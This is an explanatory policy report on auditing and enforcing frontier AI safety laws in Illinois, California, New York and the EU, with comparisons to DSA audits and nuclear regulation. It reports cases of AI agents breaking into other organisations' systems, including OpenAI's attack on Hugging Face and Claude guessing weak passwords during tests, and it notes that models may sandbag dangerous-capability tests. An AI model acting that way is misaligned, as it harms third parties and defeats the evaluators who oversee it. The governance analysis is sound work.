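Auditors can also treat missing evidence as a finding. When FTI Consulting audited X in the first round of EU audits, X said that it had done a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but couldn't produce it. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) lists this among the procedural failures behind FTI's negative opinions. Brundage and colleagues would have AI auditors treat missing evidence the same way, and assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

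### What counts as material

SB 315 doesn't define "substantially complied" or the "material deviations" that auditors must report. Financial auditors treat an error as material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, and they often start from a percentage of profit or revenue. Safety has no equivalent number, since a company that completes 99% of its tests on time may have skipped the most important one.

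The wording also leaves it unclear whether small deviations belong in the report. After asking for material deviations, the legislators asked for "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale", which could mean every deviation or only the material ones. Levi and colleagues read the provision as requiring an explanation of each deviation if the developer has not substantially complied. The safest course for an auditor is to list every deviation and explain why it did or didn't consider each one material.

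The Act also doesn't specify whether several small departures can add up to a failure, or what to do about a problem that the developer fixes during the audit. Some EU auditors had a separate category for problems that a platform fixed within the audit period. That seems fairer than ignoring either the problem or the repair.

### Worked example: testing two weeks late

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its framework to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before using it internally. The auditor finds that employees began using one new model on March 3, but the company didn't test it until March 17. The results were below the company's danger thresholds, and nothing went wrong in the two weeks before the tests.

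The late test departed from the law as well as from company policy, because Section 10 requires the developer to comply with its framework, and this framework promised testing before any internal use. The developer might object that Section 10 doesn't itself require those tests before internal use, and only requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. But the developer must still comply with what its framework promised.

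On a strict reading, the developer has failed, because it promised to test before use but only tested afterward. The good results don't change this, since nobody knew on March 3 what they would be.

Under "substantial compliance", the auditor would have to weigh the circumstances:

| What the auditor would check | Suggests a minor departure | Suggests a material one |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the model | Twelve researchers on an isolated system | Thousands of AI agents able to change the company's code |
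| Why the test was late | A scheduling mistake that staff reported | A manager knew and went ahead anyway |
| Other models that year | All tested on time | Several tested late |
| What the company told the public | It disclosed the delay | It wrote in the system card that testing came first |
| The test results | Well below the thresholds | Above a threshold |

If most of the facts matched the middle column, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer substantially complied and list the late test as a minor departure. If most matched the right column, the auditor should report a material deviation, and a finding of substantial compliance would be hard to defend. A false statement in the system card could be a separate breach of Section 10.

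The test results should probably count least. Testing first is meant to show whether a model is dangerous before anyone depends on it, and the company went without that protection for two weeks. An auditor who excuses late tests whenever the results are good will object only after people have started depending on a dangerous model.

The strict reading has a drawback too. Treating every departure as a failure would give developers more reason to write vague frameworks, which are already easier to comply with than precise ones. A sensible compromise is to report every departure but treat one as material only if it removed a protection while people or agents were using the model. Thousands of agents with access to the company's code would clearly meet that test, but twelve researchers on an isolated system probably wouldn't, because the isolation would have provided some of the same protection.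 The auditor and developer should agree on a rule like this before the audit starts, so that neither can adjust it to suit the findings.

### Graded opinions in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors give an opinion on each obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and an overall opinion. The second round of reports, published in late 2025, is the latest with a full count.

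| | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall opinions on 23 services | 1 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Opinions on individual obligations | 79% | 15% | 6% | Not included in these percentages |

These two rows can both be right because a single negative opinion is usually enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose a platform has 30 obligations and an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion on each. Its chance of at least one negative opinion is 1 − 0.94^30, or about 84%. Real failures tend to cluster, but the calculation shows why a strict rule fails almost everyone when the list of obligations is long.

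An Illinois auditor who applied the EU's approach would probably find that most developers had failed, while one who looked at the average duty would find that most had passed. Neither result would help anyone compare developers. Publishing a separate opinion on each duty would be more useful, and SB 315 allows it.

An auditor can give a negative overall opinion even when none of its individual opinions is negative. KPMG found this at X, where the auditor based its negative overall opinion on the number of open European Commission investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of its profession, but anyone can check its count against the published reports.

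Negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6% in a year, which KPMG describes as a steady improvement. Some of the drop may reflect changes in the auditing. In the first round, FTI gave X negative opinions on how it assessed and reduced major risks. No other auditor did so for any platform. X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. Albert reports that BDO followed an industry group's guidance and gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. FTI's negative opinions disappeared even though no auditor had found that X had fixed the problems.

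Auditors can argue for withholding an opinion because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. They may also worry about liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. But the public then gets no independent opinion on the obligations where it has most reason to want one. An Illinois auditor could face a similar choice, since California is already suing OpenAI. SB 315 requires a description of whether the developer substantially complied and has no provision for answering "unable to conclude".

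### Reporting and publishing

The Illinois report must include a finding on compliance, an assessment of internal controls, and an explanation of the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Brundage and colleagues would also require a clear statement of what the auditor left out and why, which is often the most useful part for an outsider. They would let the company correct factual errors in a draft, with its objections on record so that readers can see whether the auditor changed anything under pressure.

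The developer then has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions and must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Because the developer is also responsible for the summary, readers should start with the auditor's own findings and use the summary only as a guide.

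It is unclear whether the state will ever see the full audit report. The Act gives the agency and the attorney general access on request, but "with redactions". The Illinois General Assembly also exempted unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so it apparently expected officials to have some. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

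Cooley warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators and be used as evidence in a lawsuit. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. This advice is sensible for the company, but it could make the audit less useful if employees write down fewer of their doubts.

### Following up

SB 315 doesn't require the developer to fix what the auditor finds, or even to respond to the recommendations. The auditor doesn't have to return before the next yearly audit, and the developer may hire a different one by then. The state can seek fines if a developer breaks its own framework or skips the audit, but an adverse finding carries no penalty of its own.

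The EU requires a platform whose audit isn't fully positive to produce an audit implementation report within a month, explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. All 19 services with negative opinions in 2025 therefore had to respond to their auditors in public, but they could still reject the recommendations. After its first audit, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on major risks, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required.

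The third round of reports is now coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub had again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that the checks would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

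Follow-up is stricter once the Commission itself has found a violation. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu in May 2026 and on October 26 accepted the company's plan to fix some of the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *EC: Temu does not adequately check the safety of goods*. Temu has four months to carry out the plan, and an independent auditor must check the work. A developer's board could ask for similar terms in its audit contract, including a deadline for each repair and a return visit by the auditor.

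### How a wrong pass happens

An honest auditor can still clear a developer that should have failed, most likely because the audit's scope was too narrow. Developers have many models at once, including unreleased ones and versions with fewer safeguards for particular customers. An audit of the best-known public model could be accurate and still miss a much riskier one in use inside the company. In the example above, an auditor who looked only at released models would not have found the late test.

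Brundage and colleagues describe a similar mistake in security. The auditor examines the service that customers use and finds it well protected, but doesn't check the computers that store the model weights. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without the service's protections.

An auditor who sees everything can still wrongly pass a developer if the standard is weak. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law and notes that some compliance benchmarks came from the platforms themselves. EU platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Albert found that at least three auditors advised platforms to write clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any feature had launched without a required assessment. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by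 praising a developer's testing policy without checking which models had not been tested.

The evidence may be misleading. A developer could show the auditor its best records, or provide a test version of the model with stricter filters than customers get. Some models may also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Choosing samples at random and comparing the test version with the public one would catch some of this, but a Level 2 auditor still has to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

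Employees are often the best protection against staged evidence, but SB 315's whistleblower section doesn't cover reports to the auditor. It protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Other laws may protect an employee who speaks only to the auditor, and a developer could remove the doubt by promising in the audit contract not to retaliate.

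A correct pass can become wrong when the model changes. A week after the auditor leaves, the developer might give the model a new tool, relax a filter or train it further. SB 315 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. The old audit report can stay on the website without a warning that the model has changed.

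Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion should state the model version and safeguards it depends on, and should expire or be reviewed when these change significantly. They acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for a significant change. Until there is one, a buyer or insurer relying on an audit should ask the developer what it has changed since the audit ended.

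## Penalties and escalation after a poor result

An auditor can find that a developer broke its own framework, but only a public authority or a court can fine the company or force it to change. Authorities can escalate against a poor performer in steps, from questions to orders, fines or limits on selling. The European Commission has all of these powers over frontier developers. The three US states with frontier AI laws have few steps between asking for documents and going to court. Their maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

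No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws yet. California has sued OpenAI, but its two claims rest on older laws. The European Commission has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly plans to open formal proceedings against both.

### Low grades have no automatic consequences

A company that gets an F in a public rating faces no legal penalty for the grade. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 22757.15* (2026), lists four violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report a serious incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists the same four. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* adds a fifth, failing to have the yearly audit done. None of the lists mentions ratings. In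 the EU, the Commission decides for itself whether to open proceedings, sometimes after a complaint from a company that builds on the model.

A rating can still lead to a penalty indirectly, because some indicators match legal duties. xAI broke a voluntary promise when it released Grok 4 without a system card in 2025, but a large developer that released a new frontier model today without the report California requires could owe up to $1 million. If a rater notices that the report is missing, the attorney general can use that finding, whatever overall grade the company gets.

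An adverse audit finding in Illinois works in a similar way, because it could be evidence that the company failed to comply with its framework. The penalty clause is stricter than the audit, which tests for substantial compliance. Any failure to comply with the framework is a violation, and its severity affects the size of the fine. A developer that tested one model two weeks late could therefore pass its audit and still face a lawsuit, although the attorney general would probably not sue if the delay was harmless.

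### The steps under each law

The table shows what the AI laws themselves provide. State attorneys general also have older powers, such as subpoenas and consumer-protection lawsuits.

| Step | California | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois, mostly from January 2028 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Incident reports and regular risk summaries | The same, and the state can add reporting duties | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Formal requests, with fines for misleading answers |
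| Test the model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Require changes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to 3% of yearly global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who decides the fine | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Commission |
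| Limit selling | No | Only for companies that haven't filed a disclosure statement | Only for companies that haven't filed a disclosure statement | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The White House Accord has none of these steps and no penalty. A company that publicly claimed to follow it while doing something else might break consumer-protection law. California's case against OpenAI, for example, relies partly on allegedly misleading statements about safety. Such a case would punish only the false claim, so a company could avoid one by saying very little.

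### How the state penalties shrank

Lawmakers in California and New York both started with higher fines. Amendments to California's SB 53 reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's original RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026). It also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to comply, a provision missing from the amended penalty clause.

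New York also dropped its strongest limit on releasing models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original Act banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly independent audit. The amendment removed both, which made the law easier to comply with alongside California's but left the state with little besides a modest fine.

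New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and includes nothing about whether the model is safe. The listed penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

Only large developers face the fines of $1 million or more. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in yearly revenue must still report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do either. This gap matters because small companies can train dangerous models, and it will matter more if the cost of passing the computing threshold keeps falling.

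The maximum penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a developer promised to test every new model before release but didn't test five of them. In California the maximum would be $5 million if each model counted separately and $1 million if the court treated them as one failure. In Illinois it could be $13 million, with one violation at $1 million and four at $3 million each. But the Illinois law doesn't define a "subsequent" violation, so a company could argue that the higher limit applies only after an earlier case.

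### What the EU can do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a longer series of steps, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how to use them. The regulation came into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

1. **Ask questions.** A formal request must explain what information the Commission wants and why. Under the Act's rules on requests, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, it must also warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
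2. **Test the model.** The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* describes.
3. **Request changes.** According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that promise binding.
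4. **Open proceedings and fine.** The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply before deciding on a fine.

The Commission doesn't have to follow these steps in order. It can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. At that stage it can also temporarily keep a model off the market, but only if it has initial evidence of a violation and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects.

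The access rules are much stronger than those for Illinois auditors, who may have to work without taking notes. The evaluators' access can include the model's weights and everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and prepare for them.

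The European Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks a binding commitment, if the decision was based on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. No US state law has a provision as useful for the common problem of a model that changes after it passes an audit.

These powers are new and largely untested. Full enforcement for models that were on the market before August 2025 begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

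### How large are the fines?

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). The table uses a rate of about $128,000 a minute, which is that revenue divided by the 132,480 minutes in the quarter's 92 days.

| Penalty | Amount | Anthropic's revenue over |
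|---|---|---|
| First violation in any of the three states | Up to $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | Up to $3 million | 23 minutes |
| No disclosure statement for a year in New York or Illinois | $365,000 plus unpaid fees | 3 minutes |
| EU maximum, based on four quarters at this level | About $2 billion | 11 days |

The EU maximum is about 2,000 times California's limit for one violation. Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size, while a fixed amount matters less as the company grows. A developer just over the $500 million threshold would take in $1 million in about 17.5 hours.

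The $2 billion figure assumes a full year at the third-quarter rate. The Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so a fine decided in 2026 would depend on Anthropic's much smaller revenue in 2025. Four quarters at the $1.4 billion it brought in during the third quarter of 2025 would give a maximum of $168 million, less than a tenth as much. For a company growing this fast, the maximum fine therefore reflects revenue growth a year late.

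The €15 million alternative matters more for smaller companies, because it exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with annual turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €100 million, it would be 15%.

These are all maximums, and a first offender would probably pay less. Revenue is a rough measure of how much a fine hurts because it ignores costs, but even with a generous allowance for them, $1 million wouldn't be a serious expense for a company of Anthropic's size. The state fines matter more as public findings of wrongdoing than as financial penalties.

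### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its attack on Hugging Face on July 21, 2026. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena before suing on November 16.

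The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts it in October. The difference affects how long OpenAI had to answer the state's questions before the lawsuit.

The state makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents get into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social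 value.

Neither claim is brought under SB 53, though the law has been in force since January. One likely reason is that SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a fine, while Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices. Another is that the law may not cover most of the incidents. The California State Assembly analysis notes that, before passing SB 53, legislators narrowed some categories of serious incident to those that cause actual harm. These categories may therefore exclude an agent breaking into a website without hurting anyone. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because violating another statute can count as an unlawful business practice.

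California is seeking court orders against OpenAI. It also wants the company to return money or property gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits could be hard to calculate because the agents were experimental and OpenAI wasn't selling them.

California also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged incidents once, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would together owe about $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. Still, the order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

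OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals, and would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. A court may find that these steps make some of the orders unnecessary, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people before the attack.

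International Business Times UK reported on November 17 that no court had ruled on either claim. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but the November lawsuit names only OpenAI and its related companies.

Other states have used consumer law against OpenAI over a different problem, the effects of ChatGPT on its users. Florida sued in June and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, which none of the three frontier AI penalty clauses provides for. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes eight more lawsuits that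 state attorneys general filed on October 14. States have so far relied mainly on general consumer law against AI developers, partly because it already existed and partly because it covers harms much less severe than those the frontier laws define as catastrophic.

The federal government has no equivalent steps for frontier safety. In September 2026, opponents blocked a federal bill that would have required safety reviews. The FRONTIER Act, still under negotiation, could displace some or all of the state duties that these fines enforce.

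### The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is still at the first step. It has sent Anthropic and OpenAI a request for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Some headlines in October, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, described this request as an investigation.

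KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests and that the Commission had their replies on November 24. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month but might wait until January. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

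Anthropic's incidents were different from OpenAI's. A configuration mistake at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, gave Claude real internet access during cybersecurity tests that should have run in a simulated environment. Claude then got into the systems of three organisations using fairly simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords. The Commission will have to decide how far a developer is responsible for a contractor's mistake.

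The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

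The official's argument is sensible as policy, since an escaped model can do damage whether or not it is on sale. But a company might then learn only after an accident that the law applied to its test, and companies would have good reason to challenge that in court. Limits on sales would also be a weak response to an escape from testing, because the model may not be on sale. Binding promises about how the company runs its tests would address the problem more directly.

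### The nuclear regulator's Action Matrix

A regulator could make escalation more predictable by announcing in advance how it will respond to each result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for power plants since 2000, with a table called the Action Matrix. The table combines figures that the plant's operator reports with problems that NRC inspectors find.

Operators report performance indicators every quarter, including the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns for every 7,000 hours the reactor runs. Each indicator gets a colour, which is green for normal performance and changes to white, yellow and then red as performance gets worse. For shutdowns, anything above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red.

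Inspectors' findings get the same four colours. For many reactor safety problems, the NRC estimates how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red.

The colours together decide the plant's column. This is a simplified version of the matrix in use by 2025:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
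|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results are green | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or two white results | An extra inspection of the causes and repairs |
| 3 | One yellow result, or three white ones in the same area of safety | A broader inspection by a team |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow ones, or serious problems that persist | A much larger inspection, often with formal orders or commitments |
| 5 | The NRC loses confidence that the operator can run the plant safely | The plant may not operate |

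Suppose a plant has four emergency shutdowns in 7,000 hours. Its shutdown indicator turns white and the plant moves to column 2. If inspectors then find a faulty safety pump and rate the problem yellow, the plant moves to column 3, even if every other result is green. For the plant to move back, the operator has to satisfy the NRC that it has dealt with the causes.

Inspections are needed alongside operators' figures because the figures can leave out serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had considered the plant a good performer. Its inspectors had missed the problem too, so inspections help only if the inspectors look in the right places.

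### Which parts would work for AI

The most useful idea to copy from the Action Matrix is that the worst results determine the response. A red result in one area moves a plant to column 4, however good its other results are. Wang and colleagues' rating adds up points instead, so a company can make up for poor security with good public reports.

AI regulators could also copy the NRC's mild first step, an extra inspection. An inspection takes up an operator's time and causes some embarrassment, so the NRC can order one without proving that the company deserves a large fine. US state AI laws have no equivalent. An attorney general who thinks a lawsuit would be excessive can do little except send letters and subpoenas.

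For example, a regulator could treat one late safety test as a white result and ask the developer to explain it. Three late tests in a year, or a single late test that a manager knowingly allowed while thousands of AI agents were using the model, could count as yellow and lead to an outside inspection. The developer would know these consequences before it decided whether to delay a test.

The thresholds would be much harder to copy. The NRC can draw on decades of operating records from many similar reactors and detailed estimates of how equipment failures lead to accidents. Nobody can yet calculate how much a missed biology test raises the chance of an attack. AI regulators would have to base their colours on judgement, at least at first, so companies would have stronger grounds to dispute them.

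AI developers' self-reported figures are also harder to compare. Nuclear operators count emergency shutdowns by the same rules, while each AI developer chooses many of its own tests and decides what counts as an incident. A regulator would need to set common definitions before using these figures to move a company up or down. New York's new office may be able to use its rule-making powers to start setting them.

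AI regulators also have fewer inspectors with regular access. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants, whereas an Illinois auditor may visit once a year. A quarterly colour rating could be out of date within weeks if the developer releases a new model or removes a filter.

The last column would be only partly effective for AI. The NRC can keep a reactor shut, but a regulator that orders a developer to withdraw an open model can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The regulator could stop sales of a closed model, but the company could keep using it internally. An AI version would need separate limits on internal use, and it would have to apply them before release for any model whose weights the developer planned to publish.

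Public ratings could be used in such a system, but only in the first step. A specific gap in a rating, such as a missing framework, could reasonably lead to a request for information, because the company can easily settle the matter by producing the document. A fine or a sales ban shouldn't depend on a letter grade that could change with how the rater rounds scores.

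## Who pays when an audit fails

The developer pays for most of what follows an adverse finding, including repairs and any delay. When an audit wrongly passes a developer, the people the model harms bear the first losses, though they usually had no part in the audit. The frontier AI laws in Illinois and New York do little to shift those losses. Neither law imposes an extra charge for a repeat audit or makes an auditor liable for clearing a developer that should have failed.

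Illinois also uses the auditee-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor. The best evidence on the alternatives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there that changed how pollution auditors were assigned and paid. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit.

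### Who bears each cost

| Cost | When it arises | Who pays at first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | Every audit | Developer | Its customers, through higher prices |
| Repairs | Adverse finding | Developer | Developer |
| Repeat audit | Adverse finding, if someone asks for one | Developer | Developer |
| Delayed release | Adverse finding, if the developer holds back a model | Developer | Customers who have to wait |
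| Lost customers and investors | Adverse finding | Developer | Its shareholders |
| Harm to outsiders | Wrong pass | The victims | The developer or its insurer, if the victims win in court |
| Damages | Wrong pass | Whoever a court holds responsible | Insurers, up to the limit of the policy |
| Auditor's lost reputation | Wrong pass, if anyone discovers it | Auditor | Its other clients, whose clean reports lose value |

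Failing an audit causes a repeat audit, delay and lost business. The audit fee isn't really a cost of failing, since the developer pays it whatever the auditor finds. Repairs are only partly a cost of failing, because a developer that hires more testers after a bad audit is often spending money it should have spent a year earlier.

### What Illinois and New York charge for

Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. This sensibly stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it could complicate a repeat audit. Suppose a developer agrees to pay the auditor another $500,000 for a return visit if the first audit finds serious problems. That payment would depend on the result, so it may break the rule, and it would give the auditor a reason to find problems. A safer contract would set one fixed price that includes a return visit whatever the auditor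 finds. The developer could also hire someone else for the repeat.

Developers pay for the state's supervision as well. From January 2027, a year before the audits begin, the Illinois General Assembly requires each large developer to pay a pro rata share of the cost of administering the law. The state's emergency management agency estimates the cost for the year and adds any shortfall from earlier years. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a similar charge for direct and indirect costs. California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

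"Pro rata" means in proportion, but neither statute specifies in proportion to what. If supervision cost a state $3 million a year and six developers shared it equally, each would pay $500,000. If shares were based on revenue, the smaller companies would pay less. New York's new office could probably settle the question by making a rule.

Neither state ties the charge to performance. A developer whose incidents take up half the agency's time could pay the same as one that has never had an incident.

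### After a wrong pass

SB 315's fines apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a careless or false report owes no penalty under the Act. The fines wouldn't compensate victims either, because the money goes into one of the attorney general's funds.

Victims can't sue under the Act, but they could still sue the developer under other laws, for negligence for example. Suing the auditor would be harder, because US courts have often been reluctant to let outsiders sue over a careless audit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on a bad audit could sue the accountants for fraud but not for ordinary negligence. The judges worried that accountants might otherwise owe unlimited sums to people they had never heard of. Someone injured in an attack would have an even weaker connection to the auditor than that lender had. Courts in some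 other states have been more willing to let outsiders sue, but it is unclear how any court would treat an AI safety audit.

Victims could also struggle to prove that the auditor was careless. The Illinois General Assembly exempted auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the papers reach the state. A victim would probably have to sue to see the papers, and might then find that few exist, since developers can restrict note-taking.

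The developer is in a much stronger position, because it has a contract with the auditor. It may be able to sue for its losses if the auditor wrongly reports a serious departure, but it has no reason to complain about being wrongly cleared, at least until something goes wrong. An auditor worried about lawsuits therefore has more reason to avoid a harsh report than a lenient one.

New York's law may give developers another way to shift the blame, because it preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a catastrophe. New York doesn't require audits, but a developer that paid for one voluntarily could argue that the auditor should have caught the problem.

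Victims who won a case against an auditor might still collect very little. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. An auditor that charged $1 million per audit would need all its fees from a thousand audits to cover the $1 billion in damage that the state laws treat as catastrophic. A big accounting firm could pay more, but it might refuse the work if its liability were unlimited.

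Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors from some legal risks if they act in good faith and follow best practices, without creating a gap in liability. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Their model is the board the US set up in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. That board decides who may do this work, investigates auditors and fines them.

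Revoking accreditation seems a better way to discipline a small auditor than a billion-dollar claim it could never pay. The oversight body could also act on a careless audit before anyone got hurt. Revocation wouldn't compensate victims, so developers would still need enough money or insurance to do that.

Auditors have some reason to be careful because bad audits can damage their reputation. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after a scandal over its audits of the energy company Enron. But a bad audit only damages an auditor's reputation if people learn about it, and they may never learn that an auditor wrongly passed a developer if no incident follows.

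### Regulators that charge for a second visit

In some other industries, a company that fails an inspection may have to pay for the next one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets hourly rates for reinspecting food facilities. The FDA's *Food Safety Modernization Act Domestic and Foreign Facility Reinspection* (2025) also covers importers that need another inspection and companies that fail to comply with a recall order.

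The FDA charged $339 an hour for food facility reinspections involving domestic travel and $376 for those involving foreign travel in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Updates Food Facility Reinspection Fees for the Coming Fiscal Year* (2025). Two years earlier, the rates were $291 and $312. The billable hours include preparation, travel, writing reports and analysing samples, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *FDA Announces Fees for FY 2024*. A domestic reinspection with 60 billable hours would have cost $20,340 at the 2026 rate.

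The FDA also charges a reinspection fee to outsourcing facilities, which prepare customised medicines in bulk. A facility owes the fee if an inspection finds problems and the FDA has to return to check compliance. Lachman Consultants' *503B Outsourcing Facility Fee Rates for FY 2027* (2026) reports that the agency expects only 87 of these facilities to register in fiscal 2027. A regulator can evidently charge such a fee in a small industry, though frontier AI has far fewer companies.

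The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, bills individual companies for the services they receive and recovers most of the rest of its budget through annual fees, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* reports a standard hourly rate of $337 for fiscal 2026, up $19 from the year before. If the NRC billed all 1,000 hours of an extra inspection at that rate, the plant's operator would owe $337,000.

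Illinois and New York have something like the NRC's annual fee but no hourly charge for a company that causes extra work. Adding one would be fairer to developers with good records. It wouldn't do much to deter a rich developer, since 500 hours at the NRC's rate would cost only $168,500.

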